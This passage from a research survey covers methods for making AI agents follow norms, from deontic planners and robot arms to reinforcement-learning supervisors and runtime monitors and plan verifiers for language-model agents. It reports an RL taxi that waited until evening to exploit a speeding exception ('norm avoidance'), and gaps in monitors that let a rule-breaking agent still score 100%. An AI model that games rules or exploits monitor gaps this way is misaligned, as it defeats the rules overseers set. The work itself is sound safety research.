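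The worst case is a cautious standard, and it gives the same answer whether the chance of a cyclist is one in two or one in a million. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possibilities because these need not be equally likely. If the car had a reliable probability q that a cyclist was there, a builder could use the expected penalty, which is 2q for moving right and 1 for staying. But the car would then move right whenever q was below one half, which is far too reckless. The weights 2 and 1 work in the worst-case calculation because only their order matters. With probabilities, their ratio matters too, and a builder who wanted the car to stay at any risk above 1% would have to raise the weight of 2 to 100.

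Judging a violation by the agent's beliefs and judging it by the facts give the same result if the builder writes the norms in terms of what the agent believes and those beliefs are true. For example, the norms might require the car to move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and forbid it to move right if it cannot rule one out. A car that is unsure whether a cyclist is there then breaks no norm by staying, either way.

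The drawback of this agreement is that the rewritten norms no longer require quite the same conduct. A car that never looks for cyclists can never rule them out, so it never has to make way. A duty to act therefore needs to be paired with a duty to find out the relevant facts. The prohibition is safer in this respect because it keeps an unsure car where it is, and other prohibitions can likewise require an agent to hold back when it lacks information.

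Norms about beliefs also make the problem easier to compute. Engesser and Ciabattoni translate it into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which efficient solvers exist. Its input is a list of hard conditions, which the solution must meet, and soft conditions with weights. The solver looks for a solution that meets all the hard conditions and breaks soft ones with the smallest total weight. The translation works in three steps:

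1. The limits on what the agent can decide become hard conditions.
2. For each norm n, a new proposition zₙ is defined by a further hard condition, so that zₙ is true exactly when the decision violates n.
3. "Not zₙ" becomes a soft condition with the weight of n.

The translation itself takes polynomial time, provided the agent's beliefs settle every norm and condition. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented it, so its speed on realistic problems is unknown.

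Their problem contains norms but no separate goals. A builder can add a goal as another soft condition. In Avery's case, a hard condition would require the program either to answer him or to do the other work. "No violation" would be a soft condition with weight p, and "the other work gets done" would be one with weight 4, the difference between the two plans' values. The solver would then choose the plan that ignores Avery exactly when p was below 4, as in the original calculation. For a plan with several steps, the builder would also need separate propositions for the actions and facts at each moment.

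### Constraints or prices

These designs reflect a disagreement about whether a norm is more like a constraint on what the agent may do or a penalty for violations.

Penalties for violations let an agent choose between two duties it cannot both fulfil, or break a minor rule to save a life. They also handle risk better than bans or a compliance-first order. Almost anything a car does carries some chance of a violation, so a ban on plans that might break a rule would stop it from driving. Ranking plans by compliance before goals causes a milder version of this problem. If the agent ranks them by their probability of a violation, a reduction from 0.002% to 0.001% outweighs every goal it has. The expected penalty shrinks with that probability, so a tiny risk counts for little against the agent's goals.

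The case for constraints is that an agent should fulfill some duties however much it would gain by breaking them. Avery has a right to his result, but a penalty of 10 protects that right only while the program gains less than 10 by ignoring him. If the other work became worth 100, the penalty would have to exceed 94, and no finite penalty is enough for every possible goal. The program also subtracts the penalty from its own score, so Avery receives no compensation. He can't predict whether he will get an answer unless he knows what else the program has to do that day.

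Constraints are also less sensitive to mistakes. Overestimating the value of the other work by a few points can turn a compliant program into one that ignores patients, but under a constraint this error would make no difference to Avery. This matters most for an agent that estimates the value of its own goals, since any tendency to overestimate them would lead it to violate norms more often.

A sufficiently large penalty behaves just like a constraint if the list of goals is fixed and their values are limited. But a builder who chooses a penalty large enough to rule out a violation concedes that no goal can justify the violation. Norms differ, so it is reasonable to treat a patient's right to know as a constraint but not a payment deadline, since interest on a late payment works much like a price.

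A builder can use both methods in one agent, as Tummala and Inclezan do by penalizing speeding and forbidding the car to endanger pedestrians. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, describes a similar automatic controller that puts some ethical guidelines in its utility function and others in its constraints. He points out that this design provides no clear method for reasoning about how the norms interact. The builder therefore has to sort the norms into penalties and constraints beforehand and check what happens when two constraints conflict.

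Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 treats rules as a constraint on its models, requiring a model to fail a task before it works around a rule. Shams and colleagues' planner lacks the option to fail. The constraint suits most of what people ask a language model to do, since abandoning a report or a piece of code rarely breaks a law. But when the task is itself a duty, failing is another violation. If a program working for Avery's doctor could answer Avery's request only by bypassing a security check, stopping would leave Avery without the answer he is entitled to. The program would need a further rule for that case, such as handing the request to a member of staff who can answer it lawfully.

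## Compliance in robots and learning agents

The planners described so far start from facts they are given and produce a plan that a program can check. A robot has to infer from a camera image whether an object is in a forbidden area, and it may be wrong. An agent that learns by trial and error may never write out a plan for a program to check. Both kinds of agent can therefore break norms even when they have the right ones.

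### A robot arm that plans under law

Waldner and colleagues measured how often this happens to the simulated robot arm used earlier as an example of defeasible deontic logic. In each run, the arm must push a 9-centimetre cube to the cell opposite its starting cell. Each cell is 13.3 centimetres wide, and the direct route crosses the centre, which is off limits unless the sign is green. Early in each run the sign turns yellow, and the arm must then take the cube to a yellow cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green. Otherwise it turns red and the arm must stop.

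The planner receives only a camera image and the position of the arm, so it has to work out where the cube is. It chooses each push as follows:

1. A learned model turns the image into a list of numbers and predicts how a possible push would change them.
2. Small trained programs, called probes, translate the numbers into the cube's position and the colour of the sign.
3. The legal reasoner applies the rules to these facts.
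4. The planner grows a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long, and cuts off any push that it expects to put the cube in an illegal position.
5. The arm carries out the first push of the best remaining plan, and the process starts again.

Waldner and colleagues compared this law-bound agent with two others that use the same planner and the same learned model. One has no rules and only tries to get the cube close to the goal. The other penalizes illegal pushes instead of cutting them off, counting each expected violation as half a cell of extra distance from the goal. Each agent had 400 runs, covering 50 variations of each of eight tasks. A run complied if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

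The law-bound agent complied in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the agent without rules. It reached the goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 95.8% for the penalty agent and 99.8% for the agent without rules. It failed mostly because it had already broken the law by accident. When a red sign required the robot to stop, the law-bound agent always stopped, the penalty agent stopped 37.9% of the time, and the agent without rules never stopped.

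### False facts

The law-bound agent rejected every push that it expected to be illegal, but it still broke the law in more than a third of its runs because its predictions were often wrong. The predicted and actual positions of the cube differed by an average of 3.1 centimetres. A cube in the middle of its cell has only about 2 centimetres to spare on each side, so an average error can be enough to put it partly outside the cell. The error was at least 6.7 centimetres (half a cell) for one push in ten, and at least 19 centimetres (more than a whole cell) for one in a hundred.

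To find out how many violations these errors caused, Waldner and colleagues ran the same rules and planner with the true positions from the simulator. Compliance rose by 28.3 percentage points to 93%. They call this difference, caused by false facts, the grounding isomorphism gap. The legal reasoner had drawn the right conclusions from input that gave the wrong cell.

False facts can also lead an agent to derive duties it doesn't have. In 68 of the 129 cases where the law-bound agent derived the fallback duty to move the cube out of the centre, the cube wasn't there. The robot then interrupted its task to repair a breach that had never happened. A compliance rate doesn't record these interruptions, because nothing illegal occurred.

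When the planner treated the cube as larger than it is, with a safety margin of 4 centimetres, compliance rose to 88.7%, which closed about 85% of the gap. The robot also reached its goal more often, since it triggered fewer red signs. The safety margin is a modest version of the worst-case reasoning that Engesser and Ciabattoni use for a car that can't rule out a cyclist. It covers ordinary errors but not the rare ones of 19 centimetres. Waldner and colleagues chose 4 centimetres after trying several margins, and they leave open how a builder should choose one in advance.

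### One rule with several readings

"Keep the cube out of the centre cell" sounds precise, but a planner needs to know which part of the cube counts, and when. The rule could apply to the whole cube or only to its midpoint. It could apply throughout a push, or only when the cube is at rest between pushes. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four readings, counting only this rule. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied:

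| Reading | Law-bound agent | Penalty agent | Agent without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, throughout each push | 65.5 | 44.8 | 11.3 |
| Whole cube, at rest | 83.3 | 49.7 | 13.0 |
| Midpoint, throughout each push | 94.8 | 55.7 | 13.8 |
| Midpoint, at rest | 97.8 | 68.0 | 35.2 |

The main results use the first reading. Under the last reading, the law-bound agent would look almost perfect even though it moved the cube in the same way. Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap. The figures measure how much the verdict depends on the reading, but not how the robot would behave if its planner followed a different reading. A planner that tracked only the midpoint would probably let the cube come closer to the line, which would remove part of the apparent improvement.

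All four readings are faithful to the words, so the choice must depend on the rule's purpose. If the rule protects something fragile in the centre, the whole cube should stay out at all times. If it keeps a loading bay free, it may be enough that nothing comes to rest there. An engineer who has only the text has to guess. Waldner and colleagues therefore suggest that each rule include the measurement its drafters intended, which would at least let an auditor see who made the choice.

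### Changing the law during a run

The robot did respond to changes in the law. The law-bound agent moved the cube into the centre on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have while this was forbidden, and on 53.5% when a green sign permitted it.

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule three steps into each run and turned the sign white. The new rule required the robot to return the cube to its starting cell when the sign was white. When the sign changed, the cube was in the centre in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there legally, under a green sign. Following the duty to leave the centre, the robot moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs, and it returned the cube to its starting cell in 329 of the 400. A rule base with only a prohibition would have classed the cube's position as illegal in all 152 runs without giving the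 robot a way to correct it.

Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push. The system logs which rule it applied, the facts it used and the result, so an investigator can tell a mistake in perception from a mistake in reasoning. A real robot would probably do worse than this one, because the cube couldn't rotate and the sign changed colour according to the cube's true position, not the predicted one.

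### Filtering the actions of a trained agent

Waldner and colleagues' arm searches for a plan before every push. A reinforcement learning agent can do without this search. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. Like a plan, a policy determines what the agent will do, but it doesn't list the future steps or their effects, so a program has nothing to check in advance.

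One solution is to check each action just before the agent takes it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a program for this in 2021 and described it in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The supervisor sits between the trained agent and its surroundings. At each step it translates the current state into facts, adds the norms as defeasible rules, and passes both to a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from them. The supervisor then removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the best remaining one.

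Their test case was a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player's character moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Some pellets frighten the ghosts for a while, and the character can then earn 200 points for each ghost it eats. The vegan version forbids eating ghosts. The agent can only move in four directions or stay put, so it has no separate action for eating a ghost. The supervisor therefore needs constitutive norms, under which one thing counts as another. For instance, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is frightened and is at most one cell away from the cell to the north. The prover combines this norm with the ban to derive that the agent must not move north.

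These norms make the choice between readings of a rule explicit, whereas the robot's engineers had to make that choice in code. Neufeld and colleagues chose a cautious reading, under which any move that might lead to eating a ghost counts as eating one.

When the prover rules out every action, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it follows minus the number it breaks, and recommends the one with the highest score. A builder can change the norms without retraining the agent, and can trace which rule excluded an action.

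Like any filter that checks one action at a time, the supervisor may step in too late. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose usual road crosses private land that it is not allowed to enter. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, and the car then has to turn back and find another route.

### Training with a theorem prover

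Neufeld's remedy was to use the supervisor during training as well. Alongside the ordinary reward for the task, the agent receives a second signal:

R(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives that a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns a separate estimate for each signal, one for its task and one for future violations. Because the second estimate covers future violations, the agent can steer the car away from the private road long before the boundary. Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates. The first multiplies the violation estimate by a weight w and adds it to the task estimate. The second is lexicographic, comparing violation estimates first and using task estimates only to break ties.

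Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. If the penalty for each violation is 5 instead of 1, each policy's expected total is five times as large, and the policies stay in the same order. But the theorem compares policies on violations alone. Once the agent adds the two estimates together, w has to be large enough, like the penalty for ignoring Avery. Neufeld relies on an earlier result that a suitable w exists whenever a compliant policy does, but the builder still has to find it.

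The word "provable" in the title also needs care. The prover establishes whether the norms forbid an action in a given state, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will avoid the action. In tests on a small maze with one ghost, it often didn't. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
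| Ordinary training, no filter | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Training with the prover, no filter | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary training, with filter | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Training with the prover, with filter | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Both ways of combining the estimates gave the same results. Training reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about five sixths. The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned to play when eating ghosts was allowed. Training and the filter together worked best on every measure, except that the agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games, which it ran into just as it ate the pellet that frightened ghosts. Training teaches the agent to avoid situations in which it will have to break a rule, and the filter catches the mistakes that remain.

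A larger maze exposed two further problems. The lexicographic agent never left its starting position, where it ran no risk of eating a ghost. The second problem arose when Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent that combined the estimates with a weight ignored this permission because its description of the maze counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. An agent can't learn a legal distinction that its description of the environment omits, even if the prover's conclusions are correct. When Neufeld gave the agent a separate entry for each colour, it ate blue ghosts again and mostly left the orange ones alone.

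The method also failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. As in Dong and colleagues' logic, a duty to do *a* forbids every other action. Even if a second norm is "if you don't do *a*, do *b*", the agent receives the same penalty for *b* as for any other alternative to *a*. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) corrects this by counting the violations each action involves, so the agent learns to prefer the lesser breach. It also shows how to compute the prover's verdicts beforehand, which makes training much faster. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) handles contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and norms about time by adapting another technique from safe reinforcement learning.

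### Stakeholders who disagree about exceptions

In all this work the builder supplies one agreed set of norms. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, March 2026) instead allows for stakeholders who accept the same norms but disagree about when exceptions apply. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, represents each stakeholder by an "avatar", a list of the arguments that the stakeholder would raise and the arguments those would defeat.

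Suppose a self-driving taxi stops to pick up a customer on a city road where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which defeats the prohibition. Law enforcement's avatar replies that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument. Nothing defeats this reply, so the prohibition applies again. If two arguments defeat each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them.

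A defeasible rule base could reach the same verdict with an exception and an exception to that exception. But avatars let each stakeholder contribute arguments separately, without anyone having to merge them into one set of rules first.

The avatars judge the state that results from each action during training, and the agent receives −1 for every norm it has violated. As in Neufeld's method, it learns separate estimates for rewards and violations. In Alcaraz's example, the taxi sees the customer and has four options:

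| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h to the parking space | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h to the parking space | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h to the parking space | 80 | 1 |

The agent first discards the two actions that involve a violation and then picks the better of the others, which is to drive at 50 km/h. Alcaraz also tested a more tolerant version that accepts a small number of expected violations. With a tolerance of one, this version cut across a pavement to save time.

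In the main tests, the taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building on a 10 by 10 grid without speeding, stopping illegally or using the pavement. After two million training steps, it did this without a violation and scored 77 of the 79 points possible for a lawful trip. It also coped when Alcaraz randomly switched off the exception for speeding, as a human operator might.

The avatars aren't needed after training, so the stakeholders can keep their arguments private, and investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident. But the norms are built into the learned estimates. An operator can switch a familiar norm on or off if the training included such switching, but a new norm requires new training. Waldner and colleagues' arm checks its rules before every push, so it could follow a new norm at once.

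Writing an avatar by hand takes expert work. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that starts from a known norm and searches records of past decisions for the arguments that create exceptions to it. On six standard data sets, ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for the support vector machine, a common statistical method. This lead comes entirely from one set of heart-disease records; on the other five sets, the support vector machine averaged about 96% and ARIA about 94%. ARIA's advantage is that it produces a graph of arguments that people can read.

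These data sets cover subjects such as medical diagnoses, votes and types of wine, so they have little to do with norms. A more relevant test used 200 human judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and ARIA scored 98.4% on it. Alcaraz evaluated each part of the system separately, so the results do not show how well an agent would learn from avatars built by ARIA.

### Exceptions that the agent brings about

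In one version of the taxi test, the taxi lost no points for time spent empty. The rules allowed a taxi to speed when it was carrying a passenger and running late, and they treated any evening trip as late. The taxi unexpectedly waited until evening so that it could speed. It achieved the highest possible lawful score, 140.5, and the avatars recorded no violation.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Some people did something similar during the Covid lockdowns by adopting dogs so that they could go outside. The agent in Shams and colleagues' earthquake example can instead avoid triggering a duty by never testing the water. In both cases the agent's plan passes every compliance test described so far, because none of these tests covers why an exception or trigger came about.

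Alcaraz proposes tracking who brought about an exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. It then ranks its options first by violations, then by its use of exceptions it is responsible for, and last by reward. For example, a tram that may speed only when it is late would no longer wait at a stop to collect more passengers and then speed to the next one.

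Alcaraz tested this on six small examples. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them, and an agent using the new ranking did so in four. In one of the new ranking's failures, a car found its road blocked. It hadn't caused the obstruction, so it used the exception and drove on the pavement, although there was a lawful detour. A second version, which also favours routes that follow the norm even when an exception applies, got five right.

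The remaining case concerns a household energy system that may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best share of a common pool. If it leaves some energy to help the neighbours, it also becomes entitled to buy. The second version does not buy, because the system brought about the exception itself. A third version allows the purchase because helping the neighbours was a goal in its own right. This version gets all six cases right.

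Alcaraz concedes that one could prefer the second version in this last case. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Alcaraz defined norm avoidance, supplied the examples and decided which behaviour was correct, all in the same thesis. In all six examples, every action's outcome is certain, and the programmer tells the agent which states count as reaching a goal. Alcaraz offers no formal guarantee that the method prevents norm avoidance, and hasn't yet tried the system with the neural networks that learning agents need in more complex surroundings.

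## Checking the plans of language-model agents

Unlike the learning agents of the previous section, a language model can write out its plan before it acts, so a program can check the plan first. The rules usually begin as a policy in ordinary English, which the developer puts into the model's instructions. The agent acts by calling tools, such as functions that look up a booking or cancel it. Before a program can check a plan, someone has to turn the policy into conditions on these calls.

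Much of the research uses τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, especially its airline tasks. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and act on it in the other 26. The booking system will not stop a wrong decision. The airline's policy warns twice that the system does not check the cancellation rules, as noted in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026).

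### From a written policy to a formal rule

The airline does not let customers cancel a reservation once they have flown any part of it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write this rule as

∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true.

Here c is any call to the cancellation tool, and c′ is a call to a tool that checks that the customer has flown no part of the reservation. The symbol ≺ means "comes before", rid is the reservation number and r is the result of the call. The formula means that every cancellation must follow a check confirming that the customer has flown no part of the same reservation.

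The formula applies to the record of calls rather than to the flights themselves, which makes it easy to check but slightly stricter than the original rule. An agent that cancels an unused reservation without checking first breaks the formula, even though the airline would have allowed the cancellation. The stricter version suits an agent that has no other way to know the facts, because it requires a check, the kind of step that agents in the copyright benchmark most often left out.

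Other formulas compare values. For example, one requires the reservation number in a cancellation to match one that the agent has looked up.

In Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, a language model drafted the formulas from the policy and the descriptions of the tools. The researchers then went through each policy clause by clause, correcting formulas and adding missing ones. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas in total, 24 of them for the airline.

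### How translation goes wrong

Human review is needed because automatic translation is unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The review rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain, because each of those claims rests on one or two narrow studies.

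The compiler in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a policy into rules of two types. A "forbidden" rule blocks a tool while some condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks it until some condition holds. Of the candidate rules that a language model extracted, 37% for the airline and 13% for a retailer had structural defects. For instance, the retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first, but one candidate rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. Under that rule, the agent could never have used any tool.

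A program can find this kind of defect by comparing the rule with the list of tools, without understanding the policy. A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning is harder to find. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

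With the repaired rules in force, the share of database changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. These figures depend on how one reads the policy. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the airline's initial rate is 36.8% rather than 66.3%.

### A cancellation plan that omits the check

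NOMOS checks single tool calls, while Soteria also checks the whole plan, which the model has to write in a small programming language. The plan is a graph in which each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions on earlier results determine which branch comes next.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. To keep the example short, He and colleagues use only two rules: the agent must check that the customer has flown no part of the reservation, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model proposes this plan:

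1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.

Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, which tests three things:

- **Tool conditions.** Every call must meet the preconditions of its tool. The verifier works this out from what it knows at each step, namely the guaranteed results of earlier calls and the conditions of the branch.
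- **Progress.** The agent must be able to reach every step and must never get stuck. Here "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover all cases, so one branch is always open.
- **Policy.** Every formula must be true on every path. The verifier keeps a log of the calls along each path and tests the formulas where the path ends.

The plan fails the policy test because, on the path where the agent cancels, the log contains a cancellation but no check. The path where the agent stops without cancelling satisfies the rule about flown reservations, since its log contains no cancellation. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool and returns the failed formula to the model. The model can then insert the check after the lookup. It must also add a branch for partly used reservations, because the formula requires a clear result.

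This test is stricter than Dong and colleagues' optimality condition because it covers every path. Such a test caused a problem for Avery, who depended on the doctor's conduct. Soteria avoids that problem because its formulas restrict only the agent's own calls. The customer's answers and the contents of the database only determine which branch the agent takes.

Writing a complete plan for a complicated request is difficult, so Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. The model can use a sub-plan like a single tool. In an airline test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If a plan still fails, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified version.

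### Checking each call

A verified plan does not guarantee compliance, because the model may depart from it. A monitor therefore checks every call just before it runs. It adds the proposed call to the record so far and blocks the call if a formula would then be false. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 straight after the lookup, the monitor blocks the call and reports that the check has to come first. If the agent then makes the check, gets a clear result and tries again, the monitor allows the cancellation.

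Blocking alone often leaves the task unfinished. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of customer-service agents in which a filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan, so the agent has a lawful way to continue after a blocked call.

The plan also helps enforce rules about later steps. In one benchmark, an agent that writes a file must then read it back. No single call breaks this rule, so a monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce it. The plan verifier can check beforehand that every path includes reading the file back, and Soteria checks again at the end of the task.

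### What the tests found

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. They compared it with a language-model judge, two rule-based monitors and an agent with no guardrail. Conformance, the percentage of tasks in which the agent broke no formula, was 100% for Soteria with every model on every benchmark and at most 93% for the alternatives.

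A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation. The table gives the success rate of the best alternative for each model, followed by Soteria's:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
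| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The gains range from 4.7 percentage points, which is two tasks out of 43, to 43.9.

The monitor, rather than the plan check, produces full conformance. With verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor, conformance on the airline tasks was 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini. Plans seem to help more with completing tasks. Without a guardrail, Opus made the change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one, often transferring the customer to a human instead. With Soteria, it made the change in all of them.

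Some of the gains are less certain than they appear in the table. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8%, against 48.0% for one of the rule-based monitors, and the confidence intervals overlap. With Soteria, two of the models also completed fewer Toolathlon tasks, even counting those completed with violations. Opus completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. On the airline tasks, Soteria made GPT-5.4-mini about four times as expensive to run, because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

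### What full conformance means

He and colleagues measure conformance with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a score of 100% shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the policy. Whether they do depends on the people who validated them, and He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others while auditing their results.

Soteria doesn't check norms that have no formula. The airline's policy, which *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints, requires the agent to list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes" from the customer. None of the 24 airline formulas covers this requirement. He and colleagues formalised only rules that a program can enforce from the record of tool calls. The customer's answer is in the conversation, so an agent could change a booking without asking and still score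 100%.

A formula can also be looser than the rule it represents. The airline compensates passengers $100 each for a cancelled flight and $50 each for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires the agent to have seen that a flight was cancelled or delayed. Neither connects the amount to the reason, so an agent that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would still satisfy both formulas.

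### Working out which actions are still due

When a policy requires an additional action, a program can identify it. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) does this for a voice assistant that controls a car's windows, air conditioning and navigation. A language model compiles the manufacturer's policy into rules, some of which a program can execute directly. When the assistant turns on the air conditioning, for example, one rule requires it to close every window that is more than 20% open.

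Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are 0% and 10% open. The assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The program calculates the state of the car after this action, finds two windows above the limit, and returns the exact calls that would close them. If the assistant had also proposed opening all the windows to 50%, the program would have required it to close all four. Once the proposal includes the necessary calls, the program approves it.

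The calculation resembles Avery's weak beliefs, because the program assumes that the assistant will do what it intends and derives the duties that follow. The program can do this only for rules that the compiler has made executable. If the compiler can't match a required action to a real tool, the rule becomes advice, which another language model has to assess.

The system, using Claude Opus 4.8, took part in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each. It succeeded on all three attempts in 53.3% of tasks, while the organisers' baseline did so in 50.0%, a difference of one task. It succeeded at least once in 80.0% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. It used 362,000 tokens (units of text) per attempt and took 19.2 seconds per reply, compared with 82,000 tokens and 3.2 seconds for the baseline.

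Bouchekir and colleagues say the gain in reliability was small because the model drafts something different each time and the checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers the task. The scores also count other abilities, such as resolving ambiguous requests, so they don't show how often the assistant fulfilled its duties.

### Rules need a record to check

Writing rules for every airline and car is laborious. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether five general rules would be enough. These require approval before an agent deletes or cancels something, switches off a protection, pays money, sends data out or changes a device's settings. They applied an existing monitoring program to recorded runs from published benchmarks, not to live agents.

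The rules flagged 71.8% of the harmful sequences in one benchmark and 70.1% of the successful attacks in another, called AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs, which is too many for a system that blocks actions automatically.

This result was largely due to the records. Each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user can never approve a proposed action. A rule of "no payment without approval" therefore forbids every payment in these runs. The result might be different for τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where the policy requires confirmation. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of τ-bench's recorded runs, the user had given permission before the agent made a change.

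More specific rules did better. When the payment rule flagged only payees not already in the account data, false alarms in the banking runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

None of the three attack benchmarks records real times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own examples to test rules with deadlines. In one, an agent may export data only if the person consented less than 24 hours earlier. The monitor accepts an export 12 hours after consent and flags the same export after 48 hours. For a real agent, whoever writes such a rule also has to make sure the log records when consent was given.

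### Rules that require judgement

Even a complete log isn't always enough to decide whether a norm was followed. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) summarises Article 16 of Japan's data protection act as allowing a company to handle personal data only as far as its stated purpose requires, unless the person consents or an exception applies. Deciding whether a particular use is necessary for that purpose takes judgement.

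Nguyen and colleagues therefore have language models assess each action in a data-transfer plan. One model considers the law, another the business context and another the privacy risk, and a fourth makes the decision. They compared this group with a single judge on 200 cases that they had constructed, 50 of each kind. The figures are the percentage of correct answers:

| Type of case | Single judge | Group of four |
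|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 16 | 90 |
| Clearly unlawful | 100 | 100 |
| Relying on consent | 48 | 58 |
| Ambiguous | 40 | 40 |
| All cases | 51 | 72 |

The single judge called most actions unlawful, so its perfect score on violations means little. The group's main effect was to correct this bias. On ambiguous cases, both were right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. Both used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in 2025, so current models may do much better. The method also assesses each action separately, so it cannot check the order of actions, even with a newer model.

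A builder can use judges only for the rules that ordinary code can't check. *PROBE* (2026) has 20 policies for a flight-booking agent, and code can check 16 of them. The other four require judgement about questions such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change or whether the agent revealed internal pricing.

### Which deontic concepts survive

Most formal rules in these systems require one call to come before another, require a call to follow, or forbid a call. They preserve obligations and prohibitions but mostly omit explicit permissions. Both rule types in NOMOS block calls, and none of the seven rule types in the car assistant's compiler is a permission. In Soteria, the airline's rule that customers may add bags but not remove them becomes a restriction on changing bags. Adding a bag is permitted only in the weak sense that no formula forbids it.

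Exceptions therefore have to go into the rule itself, which is less convenient than using defeasible rules. Soteria's formula for cancellations lists four grounds: a booking made within 24 hours, a flight cancelled by the airline, business class and insurance.

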